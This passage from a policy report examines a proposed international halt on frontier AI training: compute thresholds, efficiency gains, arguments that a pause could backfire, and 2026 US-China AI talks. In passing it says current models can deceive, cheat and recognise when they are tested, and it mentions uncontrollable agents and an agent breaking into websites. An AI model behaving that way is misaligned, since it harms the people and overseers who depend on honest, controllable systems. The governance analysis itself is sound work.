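| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5.7 |
| 4-fold | 1.0 × 10^27 | 4.5 |
| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10^27 | 3.5 |

Sixfold is slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' range, but their data come from before AI agents could do much research, so planning for it isn't unreasonable. During a halt, companies could no longer test new methods in large training runs, which would slow progress by an unknown amount.

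Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. If training became three times as efficient each year, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single H100 after two and a half years to give the same protection. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would cover ordinary PCs within five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. After five years, the hidden cluster of 100 chips would need about eight months to match the largest training runs of 2025, down from 160 years at first.

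A treaty body could keep lowering the ceiling on training computation to offset more efficient methods, but after five years the ceiling would have to be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which the draft treaty currently requires any approval. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computation, though a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed.

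Training limits also don't cover improvements that come from letting a model reason longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules based on the size of the initial training run would become less effective if companies relied more on such reasoning. MIRI's draft has the same gap, since people could get better results from existing models without training anything.

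### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the non-profit EleutherAI, made the best-known case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, written for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. One of her concerns was that capability would jump suddenly when the pause ended. During a four-year halt, for example, the world's stock of AI chips might double each year and algorithms might become three times as efficient each year. Developers would then resume with 16 times the chips and algorithms 81 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to about 1,300 times as much computation. Without the halt, the same increase would have come gradually, leaving more time to notice problems.

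A treaty body could avoid most of this jump by raising the limit in steps, perhaps tenfold a year. MIRI's draft would also let the council cap chip production, and its research restrictions would slow improvements in algorithms. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts later looked for similar jumps in other technologies that had been paused and found little sign of them. This is mildly reassuring, but few of those technologies depended on a stock of equipment that kept growing while people couldn't use it.

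Belrose also expected the least careful researchers to move to countries that hadn't paused, or to work for them remotely. Those countries would gain influence over AI, and illegal laboratories would pay less attention to safety than the legal ones they replaced. Scher and colleagues largely accept this argument about a national pause. In 2025 they estimated that the United States could stop alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that the two countries could stop together for perhaps two years before someone else did. Belrose's argument is therefore strong against a law like the one Sanders and Casar propose if other countries don't follow, but weaker against a treaty with inspectors.

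Her remaining objection was that safety researchers need capable models to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers mostly did theory, and MIRI considers its own work from that time a failure. She argued that a pause would push the field back towards theory. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers would still have the models of 2026, which can deceive, cheat and recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's August study showed that even small models can be useful for research. But researchers couldn't study the more powerful systems in which MIRI expects the hardest problems.

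### Lifting the halt too early, or never

Belrose predicted that progress in other countries would restrict how long any pause could last. As those countries caught up, governments that had paused would feel pressure to end the pause quickly, whatever safety researchers had found, and would be less willing to raise the limit in steps.

A similar halt on nuclear tests lasted nearly three years. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, with no inspectors to check. France, which hadn't joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Within two months of resuming, the Soviet Union had set off dozens of bombs, including the largest ever. None of these decisions depended on evidence that testing had become safer. The treaty that followed in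 1963 left underground tests legal, partly because they were hard to detect.

A halt could also last longer than the reasons for it. The public would blame an official who certified a system that later killed people, but hardly anyone would notice a benefit that came ten years late. Developers would want the halt to end, but after a decade they might have moved into other businesses, along with many of the people who could have supplied the evidence. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it banned quieter supersonic aircraft too, and it was still in force in 2025, when President Trump ordered its repeal.

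In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, part of the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett worried that a temporary pause could become permanent and that maintaining it might require something close to a world government. Heninger replied that regulation has stopped progress in single industries before, while the rest of society carried on much as usual. His examples make a global police state seem less likely, but they also support Barnett's worry that a halt could last indefinitely.

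An expiry date would prevent a halt from continuing through neglect. But if the halt lapses unless every major power renews it, any one of them can end it by doing nothing, which again risks lifting it too early. It might be better to keep the halt in force by default, pay independent researchers to work on the release condition, and require the judges to publish their reasons whenever they reject the evidence. Governments would have to fund that research for years without knowing whether it would succeed.

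### The talks between the United States and China

MIRI's plan starts with small steps, such as secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. By late 2026 the US and China had agreed on part of this. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ even on the technology's name ("super intelligence" in the American text, AI in the Chinese one).

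The channel still needed rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to share (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Bessent has said the talks could also cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of hacking and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

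In November Bessent added that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Shared testing is the part of the talks most relevant to a conditional halt, because the two countries couldn't agree that a model had met a release condition without tests they both trusted.

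Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military action without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government put this in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither explained how anyone would monitor it.

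None of these announcements includes limits on training runs, a count of chips or access for inspectors. Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), though he still rejects global ones. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.
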